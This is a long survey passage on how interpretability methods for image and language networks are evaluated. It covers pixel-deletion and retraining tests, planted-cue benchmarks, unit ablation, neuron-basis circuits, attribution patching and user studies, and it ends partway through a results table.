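For the deletion score, a program removes pixels from the image, from most to least important, and plots the class probability against the share of pixels removed. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 in four equal steps, the area is about 0.19. If it goes from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the area is about 0.51. For the insertion score, the program starts with a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

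| Method, applied to ResNet-50 | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Occlusion | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Occlusion scored worst of the methods compared, even though it directly measures the effect of removing pixels. A fixed-size square is a poor fit for objects of different sizes.

The main weakness of both scores is that images with holes are unlike the network's training images. The probability may fall because the evidence is gone or because the holes themselves disrupt the classification. Holes can also create false evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues point out that the network may classify an oval region restored on a plain background as a balloon. To reduce this problem, they used a blurred background for insertion. For deletion, they filled the holes with a constant value, because a good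 classifier can often compensate for a small blurred region using its surroundings.

Sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, according to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022). The paper recommends deletion, arguing that its early steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas insertion starts far from one. But the paper's own method produces sharp maps and does best at deletion, so the recommendation also favours that method.

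### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with the unfamiliar images by training a new network on them. Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
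3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

If the maps identify the informative pixels, the new network has little left to learn from and its accuracy is low.

ResNet-50 classified 76.7% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from a loss of information.

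They then removed the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest:

| Ranking | Accuracy after retraining (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% |
| Random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |

By this measure, the gradient was worse than choosing pixels at random. However, this ranking kept the signs of the derivatives, so pixels with large negative values came last. When Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by the squared derivative, which gives the same order as the absolute value, the results were slightly better than random. This is the fairer result for Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps, which used absolute values, but it is still a poor one for a method meant to find important pixels.

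SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared derivatives over noisy copies of the image. In the examples Hooker and colleagues examined, it seemed to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Objections to retraining

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the retrained network is not the one the maps describe. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were probably informative. If it does not, the maps may be wrong, or other pixels may carry the same information. For example, a network might recognise Pomeranians only by their faces. A perfect map would highlight the face, but a network retrained without faces could learn to use the tail, and the map would get a bad score.

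The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that detects whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. Removing the pixels that a good map highlights leaves a hole where the object was, so the retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image. Accuracy stays high, and the good map again gets a bad score.

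Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, fills each hole with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's shape harder to detect. They found that retraining then made little difference to the results, so they left it out, which cut computation by up to 99%.

ROAR also rewards maps for being blurry. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) showed this with two rankings that contain no information about the network. One removed random pixels from photographs of birds, and the other removed a random rectangle of the same area. With half the image removed, accuracy after retraining was 71% for the scattered pixels and 28% for the rectangle, because a rectangle can hide the whole bird while scattered gaps leave it recognisable.

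Song and colleagues then blurred the saliency maps of several methods before running the test. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, even though it uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had reported a similar effect. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, but smoothing the method's maps made the two about equal.

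The preference for blurry maps may explain part of SmoothGrad-Squared's large advantage. It is a less convincing explanation for the plain gradient's poor result, because the random ranking, which the gradient did not clearly beat, also removes scattered pixels.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) offers another way to avoid the leak that Rong and colleagues found. It trains and tests the network on images with missing patches, chosen independently of the image and its class, so the patches' positions cannot reveal the class.

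### A dataset with an irrelevant block

ROAR measures only what happens when the highest-ranked pixels are gone. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of the ranking instead. They trained one network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images that kept only those with the smallest:

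DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

The result should be positive if large gradients mark informative pixels. For simple fully connected networks, it was positive on photographs of house numbers, but usually no better than random on Fashion MNIST. For ResNets on two sets of object photographs, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

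Because nobody knows which pixels a network uses in such photographs, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, whose images each have two blocks stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains an irrelevant square pattern that is the same in every image. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Blanking out the irrelevant block left almost every prediction unchanged, but the gradient maps still highlighted both blocks.

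When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the maps highlighted only the digit. This supports their explanation that the gradient also highlights places where the digit appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They proved a version of this for a network with one very wide hidden layer. If an image has ten positions and the signal can appear only in the first five, there is an optimal classifier whose gradient is equally large at all five and zero at the others, so the gradient doesn't show which of the five holds the signal in a given image.

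The gradient may still measure sensitivity correctly here. Adding a stroke of a digit to the irrelevant block might well change the score, even though the pattern already there does not influence the decision.

Feature leakage also depends on how the network is trained. In networks trained adversarially, on images slightly altered to cause errors, the gradients highlighted only the digit. These networks also had positive DiffROAR scores on the photographs.

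### Networks with planted flaws

Other researchers trained networks to rely on a misleading cue and checked whether the maps revealed it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed all the birds in their training data in front of a sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds with the matching animal, so it had learned to use the backgrounds.

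Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the background. The SSIM was 0.62 for the gradient, 0.60 for the deconvnet, 0.58 for guided backpropagation and almost zero for random noise. They concluded that the methods can reveal this flaw.

The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of its labels swapped and compared its maps for the mislabelled images with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps gave little indication that a label was wrong.

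The background test did not show whether a map would also highlight a cue that the network ignores. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In one version, they added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. They called a network flawed if adding the cue to other images made it choose the associated class more than 85% of the time, and normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

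The table shows how closely the maps matched an ideal map of the tag, again measured by SSIM. All the images contained the tag.

| Method and network | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, flawed network | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, normal network | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Guided backpropagation, flawed network | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation, normal network | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

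Guided backpropagation matched the tag best when the network relied on it, but it also produced the strongest false alarms on the X-rays. On the dog images, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored it than when the network relied on it. A bright tag on a saliency map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

Maps were even less helpful when the researcher did not know what to look for. A map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues found that maps of ordinary images did not reveal that the network was flawed. All the methods also performed poorly on a third kind of cue, a blurred background, even on images that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues advise using saliency maps only to check a specific suspicion about a visible cue, on images that contain it and for the class associated with it.

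In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted triggers small enough to locate precisely. They trained a ResNet-50 to change its answer when a small picture appeared anywhere in the image. For example, a smiley face made it answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. They applied 16 methods to 100 images with such triggers and correlated each map with the trigger's true position. They then repeated the test on a VGG network.

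Most methods did not clearly beat a simple edge detector. The plain gradient was modestly better on average, and only occlusion, the 2013 method of Zeiler and Fergus, was consistently better. The test may favour occlusion, because each trigger was a single compact patch that a grey square can easily cover. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has difficulty with small features, large features and combinations of features. They also gave every method images that already contained the trigger, which an engineer looking for an unknown flaw would not have.

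### How the choice of test changes the verdict

By late 2026, researchers commonly combined several of these tests. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) evaluated a new relative of Grad-CAM with deletion, insertion, localisation and randomisation tests. They acknowledged that deletion and insertion use images unlike any the network has seen. Computing time still influences which methods researchers compare. They left Score-CAM out of their main comparison because it needs a forward pass for every feature map and was about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods.

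*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, September 2026) shows how much the details of a deletion test can matter. The study used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Image patches were removed in four ways: making them black, making them white, setting them to the scan's lowest brightness, or attention masking, which excludes them from the transformer's computation. The table gives the deletion scores for three of these.

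| Method (lower is better) | Black | Lowest brightness | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method looks about as good as random, and HiResCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the poor separation to the unnatural images that a fixed fill value creates. They also report that which of the two best methods ranks first depends on how the patches are removed, but those differences are smaller than the statistical uncertainty.

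Most of the methods highlighted the lesion in the malignant example, yet their scores differed considerably, so looking at the maps would not have been enough to rank them. The classifier was right for only 57% of the test scans, and the ranking might be different with a more accurate classifier.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking because it removes a patch without putting anything in its place. Convolutional networks such as AlexNet have no equally simple option. Their filters need a value at every position, so anyone who tests a saliency map by removing pixels must choose replacement values.

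## Experiments that switch off units

Ablation can isolate the effect of a single unit, which occlusion cannot do. The researcher leaves the image unchanged, switches off one unit and measures how the output changes. If Zeiler and Fergus's dog-face map detects dog faces, as its pictures suggest, switching it off should make the network worse at recognising dogs.

At first, researchers rarely tested whether a unit's selectivity was related to how much the network depended on it. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) listed earlier studies that had highlighted selective units, including Zeiler and Fergus's, and none had tested this.

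### Random combinations of units

An early reason for doubt was that single units might not be special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared single units with random mixtures of units. Fergus and Erhan, who had both helped develop ways of picturing single units, were co-authors.

Let φ(x) be the list of a layer's activations for an image x. To find the top-activating examples of unit i, a researcher ranks images by φ(x)·e_i, where e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues ranked them by φ(x)·v instead, where v is a list of random weights. An image with activations (2, 0, 5) scores 5 for the third unit and 1.2 + 0 + 3 = 4.2 for the random direction v = (0.6, −0.5, 0.6).

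Szegedy and colleagues compared the top images for single units with those for random directions, using a network for handwritten digits and AlexNet. The images for a random direction looked as closely related as those for a single unit. They concluded that the meaning lies in the layer's activations as a whole. Their result also weakens the evidence from displays of a unit's top nine images, because a coherent set can come from a mixture of units that has no special role in the network.

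Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) instead measured how closely the area where a unit is active matches the area that people have labelled as a concept, such as a bed. The score is the overlap between the two areas divided by the total area they cover. The paper then applied a random rotation to the activations of AlexNet, so that each new direction was a mixture of units. The rotation is reversible and so loses no information, but the match with labelled concepts became significantly worse. Single units in this network therefore correspond to visual concepts better than random mixtures do.

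### Feature maps that respond to one class

Even a close match does not show that the network needs the unit. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a measure of how selective a unit is for one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_other is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for pomeranians and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured the increase in the network's error. In convolutional networks, they switched off a whole feature map each time.

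A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage switching it off caused. In a small, fully connected network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective feature maps were no more important than others.

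Morcos and colleagues warned that analysing highly selective units, or building optimal images for them, may be misleading. They also acknowledged that their evidence was incomplete, because they had measured selectivity for whole classes and a unit can be selective for a feature that many classes share, such as fur.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that average accuracy over all classes can hide severe damage to a few. They studied an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, in which one feature map responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". A loss of 23 points in one of 365 equally large classes lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points. Switching off another map, which responded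 to waterfalls, lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

More than half of the maps in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. With 365 classes and only 200 test images for each, some large drops could occur by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment after a random rotation, removing one mixed direction at a time. The largest drops were smaller than those for the real feature maps, so chance does not fully explain the drops.

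They also tested whether what a map appears to represent predicts its role. They gave a simple classifier scores for how well each map matched 1,198 visual concepts, and trained it to name the class that would be harmed most by switching that map off. After learning from three trained copies of the network, it was right for 39% of the maps in two other copies, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

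The two studies are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues point out. They also agree that selective maps matter little to overall accuracy. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablation shows only how a trained network uses its units, not whether it had to develop selective units to perform well. Researchers would have to change the training to find that out.

### The sentiment neuron

Karpathy and colleagues had interpreted LSTM cells by colouring text, but had not changed the cells' values. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) observed a cell and also set its value in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, usually one character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took about a month and used no sentiment labels.

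Radford and colleagues then fitted a simple classifier to the network's final cell values to separate positive from negative reviews. A threshold on one unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

They also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were favourable at +1 and unfavourable at −1, although the unfavourable ones sometimes contained positive sentences. This is causal evidence that the unit can influence the output.

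Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed the sentiment neuron from a sentiment classifier. The classifier became only slightly worse, and in some cases it may have improved. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment neuron.

The two results can both be true because they concern different things. The classifier is a separate program that takes the network's activations as input. Its success without the neuron shows that other units also carry information about sentiment, but not how switching the neuron off would affect the language model's own predictions. Radford and colleagues did test the model's own output, but they held the neuron at extreme values throughout a text, and the model may depend on it much less in normal operation.

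Another weakness is that the network's final state depends heavily on the end of the text, according to the summary of Donnelly and Roegiest's paper from Kira Systems, where both worked. Radford and colleagues had likewise suspected that their model focused on the last few sentences of a document. A bad review that ends with a kind remark might therefore look positive.

Researchers studying later models have looked for sentiment in combinations of units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction in a model's activations captures most of the sentiment, and that intervening on this direction changes the model's behaviour.

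### Units that track singular and plural

In one case, ablation clearly confirmed an interpretation. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied how an LSTM network predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. The network had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text.

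Lakretz and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the network gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units had an exceptional effect on accuracy, unit 776 only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. The table gives the accuracy for sentences with a second noun between subject and verb.

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
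|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Drop below 10 points |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0% | 78.3% | Drop below 10 points |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Drop below 10 points | 54.2% |
| The boy near the car | 99.2% | Drop below 10 points | Drop below 10 points |

Without the relevant unit, the network performed at about chance level, or 50%, when the two nouns differed in number.

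The gate values show how these units work. At the subject, the input gate opens and the subject's grammatical number enters the memory cell. After a short delay, the input gate closes while the forget gate stays near 1, so the second noun does not overwrite the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb. The weights from each unit to the output have opposite effects on singular and plural verb forms.

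Another unit, 1150, appears to control the storage. Its activity stays positive from the subject to the verb, even across a relative clause, and drops immediately afterwards. Its exceptionally strong connections to both number units push their forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0.

The units' activity, their connections, and the damage from switching each one off thus all supported the same conclusion. Lakretz and colleagues also reproduced the main findings in networks trained from different random starting weights. The results still depended on the choice of test sentences. On a mixed collection of natural sentences, switching off the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but switching off the singular unit had no comparable effect, so a researcher who used only that collection could have missed the singular unit.

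*What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in other LSTMs. Dropping an arbitrary unit had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping one that specialised in certain labels made the network predictably worse on those labels.

### How redundancy hides a role

Lakretz and colleagues found that switching off any single unit in their LSTM did not noticeably harm its performance on simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy". Since the network must still store the subject's number to handle these sentences, they identified ten further units whose output weights also separated singular from plural verbs. These units encode the number of the most recent noun, which is enough when no other noun comes between the subject and the verb. Switching off all ten together reduced accuracy significantly more than switching off random sets of ten.

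Ablating one unit at a time missed these units because the others compensated for the one removed, just as the score for a dog can stay high when its face is covered but its tail is visible. Testing every combination is rarely possible. A network with 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and more than 10²⁴ sets of ten. Lakretz and colleagues found the right set only because they could use the output weights to choose which units to try.

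Training can encourage such redundancy. Dropout, a common technique, switches off random units at each training step, and Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can become robust to this by copying the same information to several units. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet, switching off any single feature map in that layer caused a much smaller drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class, and fewer of the maps had a recognisable meaning.

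Ablating a single unit can also suggest a role that disappears when other units change at the same time. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from a language model that classifies emotions in text. For one sentence about a horror podcast, changing neuron 700 altered the predicted sentiment, but changing it together with neurons 436 and 744 did not.

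The results also depend on the value that replaces a unit's activation, and no value is neutral. Zero may be unusual for a unit that is normally active, so some researchers use its average activation instead. In the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos and colleagues, however, setting feature maps to their average did more damage than setting them to zero.

### Why researchers turned away from single units

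Many units were also hard to describe simply. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units in the fully connected layers of an image classifier tended to respond to various concepts. For one of them, activation maximisation kept producing a mixture of a yellow dog and a bathtub. A popular explanation for such polysemantic units was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that this is only one possible cause, since a network could also have no more features than units but store them in directions that do not line up with its units.

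In language models, a unit's apparent meaning could also depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, and each dataset suggested a clear but different interpretation. The sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from a collection of novels described people taking out documents or other objects.

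Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences:

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top-activating sentences of a neuron | 80% |
| Top-activating sentences of a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to resemble one another, but they come from a different cluster in each dataset. The researchers recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets.

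By 2023, many researchers had stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Anthropic and others instead trained sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features chosen from a much larger set.

### The return to neurons in 2026

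Part of the problem may have been which numbers researchers called neurons. A transformer layer contains an MLP, which computes a large set of activations with a nonlinear function and then mixes them into a shorter list. The model adds this list to the residual stream, a running sum that later layers take as input. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations before the mixing with the outputs after it.

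They used the same kind of grammatical task as Lakretz and colleagues, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have", and the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Their aim was to find a circuit, a small set of neurons that accounts for the choice of verb. They judged each circuit by two tests:

- Faithfulness: If they set everything outside the circuit to its average activation, the preference for the correct verb should survive.
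- Completeness: If they set the circuit itself to its average activation, the preference should disappear.

A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect result on both tests. Circuits built from MLP outputs had to be about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual activations are more meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. The neurons that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied were entries in BERT's final hidden state, which comes after the activations are mixed, so their result does not rule out that MLP activations are easier to interpret.

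Individual neurons in Llama could also have a large effect. Arora and colleagues rescaled one neuron that seemed to promote the names of capitals, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (Austin to Texas, for example). They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

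Cammarata's reinterpretation of the cat-and-car unit is part of a broader argument that most neurons are understandable. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% have one main function and about 7% have two related ones, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes and on what counts as one function.

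According to Cammarata, a neuron's apparently unrelated responses often develop from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might have called it polysemantic. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

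Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested some of these ideas in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by switching off activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only a few of its blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks increased the model's loss by 2.9%.

They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text is unrelated to a given neuron. In a harder test, they switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage they considered repairable. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

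In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) approach the question by looking at what neurons output. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so it can respond to unrelated inputs and still make the same contribution each time. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on the neuron's activations did not mention the name.

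Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found redundancy, as they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

### How many neurons a model needs

Critics question whether these findings make large models understandable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. As models grow, the share falls but the number rises:

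| Model family | Sizes tested (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The same critic notes that Tigges and colleagues did not touch one block, which processes every token. With that block included, their model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

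These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 100 neurons because the experiments set different tests. Arora and colleagues measured only the model's preference for one verb form over another, and set the neurons outside the circuit to their average values. inneratom-ai set those neurons to zero and required the model to predict ordinary text almost as well as before. A person might be able to understand one decision at a time, but 286,000 neurons for a single token are far too many to read.

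testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises the problem of Bolukbasi and colleagues again. A main purpose of this research is to discover unexpected behaviour, which may appear only on inputs unlike those in the test data. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail on exactly those inputs.

### Gradients as estimates of interventions

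Testing every neuron by ablation takes one forward pass per neuron, so Arora and colleagues used gradients to choose the candidates. Let m be a measure of the output, such as the score of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. If a neuron's activation changes from a to a′, then

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ ∂m/∂a · (a′ − a)

One backward pass gives the derivative of the measured quantity m with respect to every neuron's activation. Setting a neuron's activation a to zero changes m by an estimated −a · ∂m/∂a, which is gradient times input with the opposite sign, applied to an inner unit instead of a pixel.

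Researchers often take the replacement activation a′ from a run on a second input. In activation patching, they run the model on "The parents" but replace one activation with its value for "The parent", and check whether the prediction changes from "are" to "is". Attribution patching uses the formula to estimate the effect of patching each neuron separately, with two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

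The estimate is exact if m changes along a straight line between a and a′. It can fail if the line bends. Suppose m = 3 · max(0, a − 1):

| Change in a | Derivative at the start | Estimated change in m | Actual change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 to 2 | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| From 4 to 0 | 3 | −12 | −9 |
| From 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The second estimate is too large because m stops falling once a is below 1. The third misses the effect completely because m is flat at the starting point. Saliency maps have the same saturation problem, but here it occurs inside the network.

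Averaging the derivative between 4 and 0, as integrated gradients does, corrects the error in this example. The derivative is 3 for three quarters of the distance and 0 for the rest, so its average is 2.25, and 2.25 · (−4) = −9. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) had already used a related score, called conductance, to rank the hidden units of a network that classifies sentiment. Almost all of the 256 filters it examined contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both.

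In large language models, integrated gradients is slow and often noisy. Arora and colleagues needed ten backward passes for it and got better circuits from RelP, which needs only one. RelP treats some parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, as constants during the backward pass. It is therefore related to layer-wise relevance propagation, whose maps can lose information about the later layers. But Arora and colleagues used the scores to select neurons and then tested the selection by ablation in the original model.

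That check matters because a gradient describes the effect of changing one neuron while the others are left intact. Adding up the estimates for many neurons ignores their interactions. If two neurons duplicate each other and the output is saturated, both can receive a score of zero, and the search will miss them just as single ablations do.

Shone and Dunlap also depend on gradients. To find which words a neuron promotes, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced in 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how each number in one list responds to small changes in each number in another. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts and uses the result to translate the model's internal activity into words.

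Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that gradients at some positions are so noisy that they corrupt this average. Their revised J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate table for each group and gives little weight to groups that produce poor results. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Like the original, it produces a single table for each layer, so it gives the same reading for the same activation in every context, even where the effect differs.

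## Experiments with people who use the pictures

An accurate picture is of little use if people misread it, so some researchers test visualisations on the people who use them. In many of these experiments, participants study some pictures and then predict which new image will excite a unit, what the network will answer, or whether its answer is wrong. In others, participants rate how clear or trustworthy the pictures seem. Researchers can check every prediction, but ratings usually have no correct answer, and people can be satisfied with a map that does not help them predict anything.

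### Predicting which image excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues compared optimised images with ordinary photographs. Participants saw reference images for one feature map of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs activated that feature map more strongly, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The reference images were either made with a refined form of activation maximisation or were ImageNet photographs with extreme activations.

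| Reference images | Participants | Accuracy, optimised | Accuracy, natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that activate the map strongly, nine weakly | 10 | 82% | 92% |
| Nine that activate the map strongly, nine weakly | 23 | 72% | 91% |
| One that activates the map strongly | 23 | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference images, participants' accuracy was close to 50%. The optimised images therefore helped, but the photographs, which the researchers had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people. Accuracy was slightly higher for feature maps chosen for their clear visualisations than for ones chosen at random, but the difference was not significant.

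The task was designed to be easy. With nine reference images of each kind, the strongly activating new photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, and the weakly activating one was in the bottom 20. The results do not show whether people can predict the weaker activations that make up most of a feature map's effect on the output.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) objects that people can solve such tasks by grouping similar images. If the weakly activating references and one of the new photographs show corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. The paper's control replaces the strongly activating references with uninformative images, which should reduce accuracy to 50% if the task measures only understanding of the unit. Three of Borowski's participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.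 But people reached 73% accuracy with a single strongly activating photograph, so the weakly activating images cannot explain the whole result.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Photographs may not show which feature excites a unit, because features such as dog eyes and dog faces usually appear together. Supporters of optimised images argue that those images isolate the feature responsible.

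Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* with 323 crowdworkers and two experts, the study's first two authors. They made two copies of a photograph and covered one square in each, choosing the position that lowered the feature map's activation most for one copy and least for the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the feature map more. Each condition had 50 crowdworkers, and guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

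| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | 67% | 69% |
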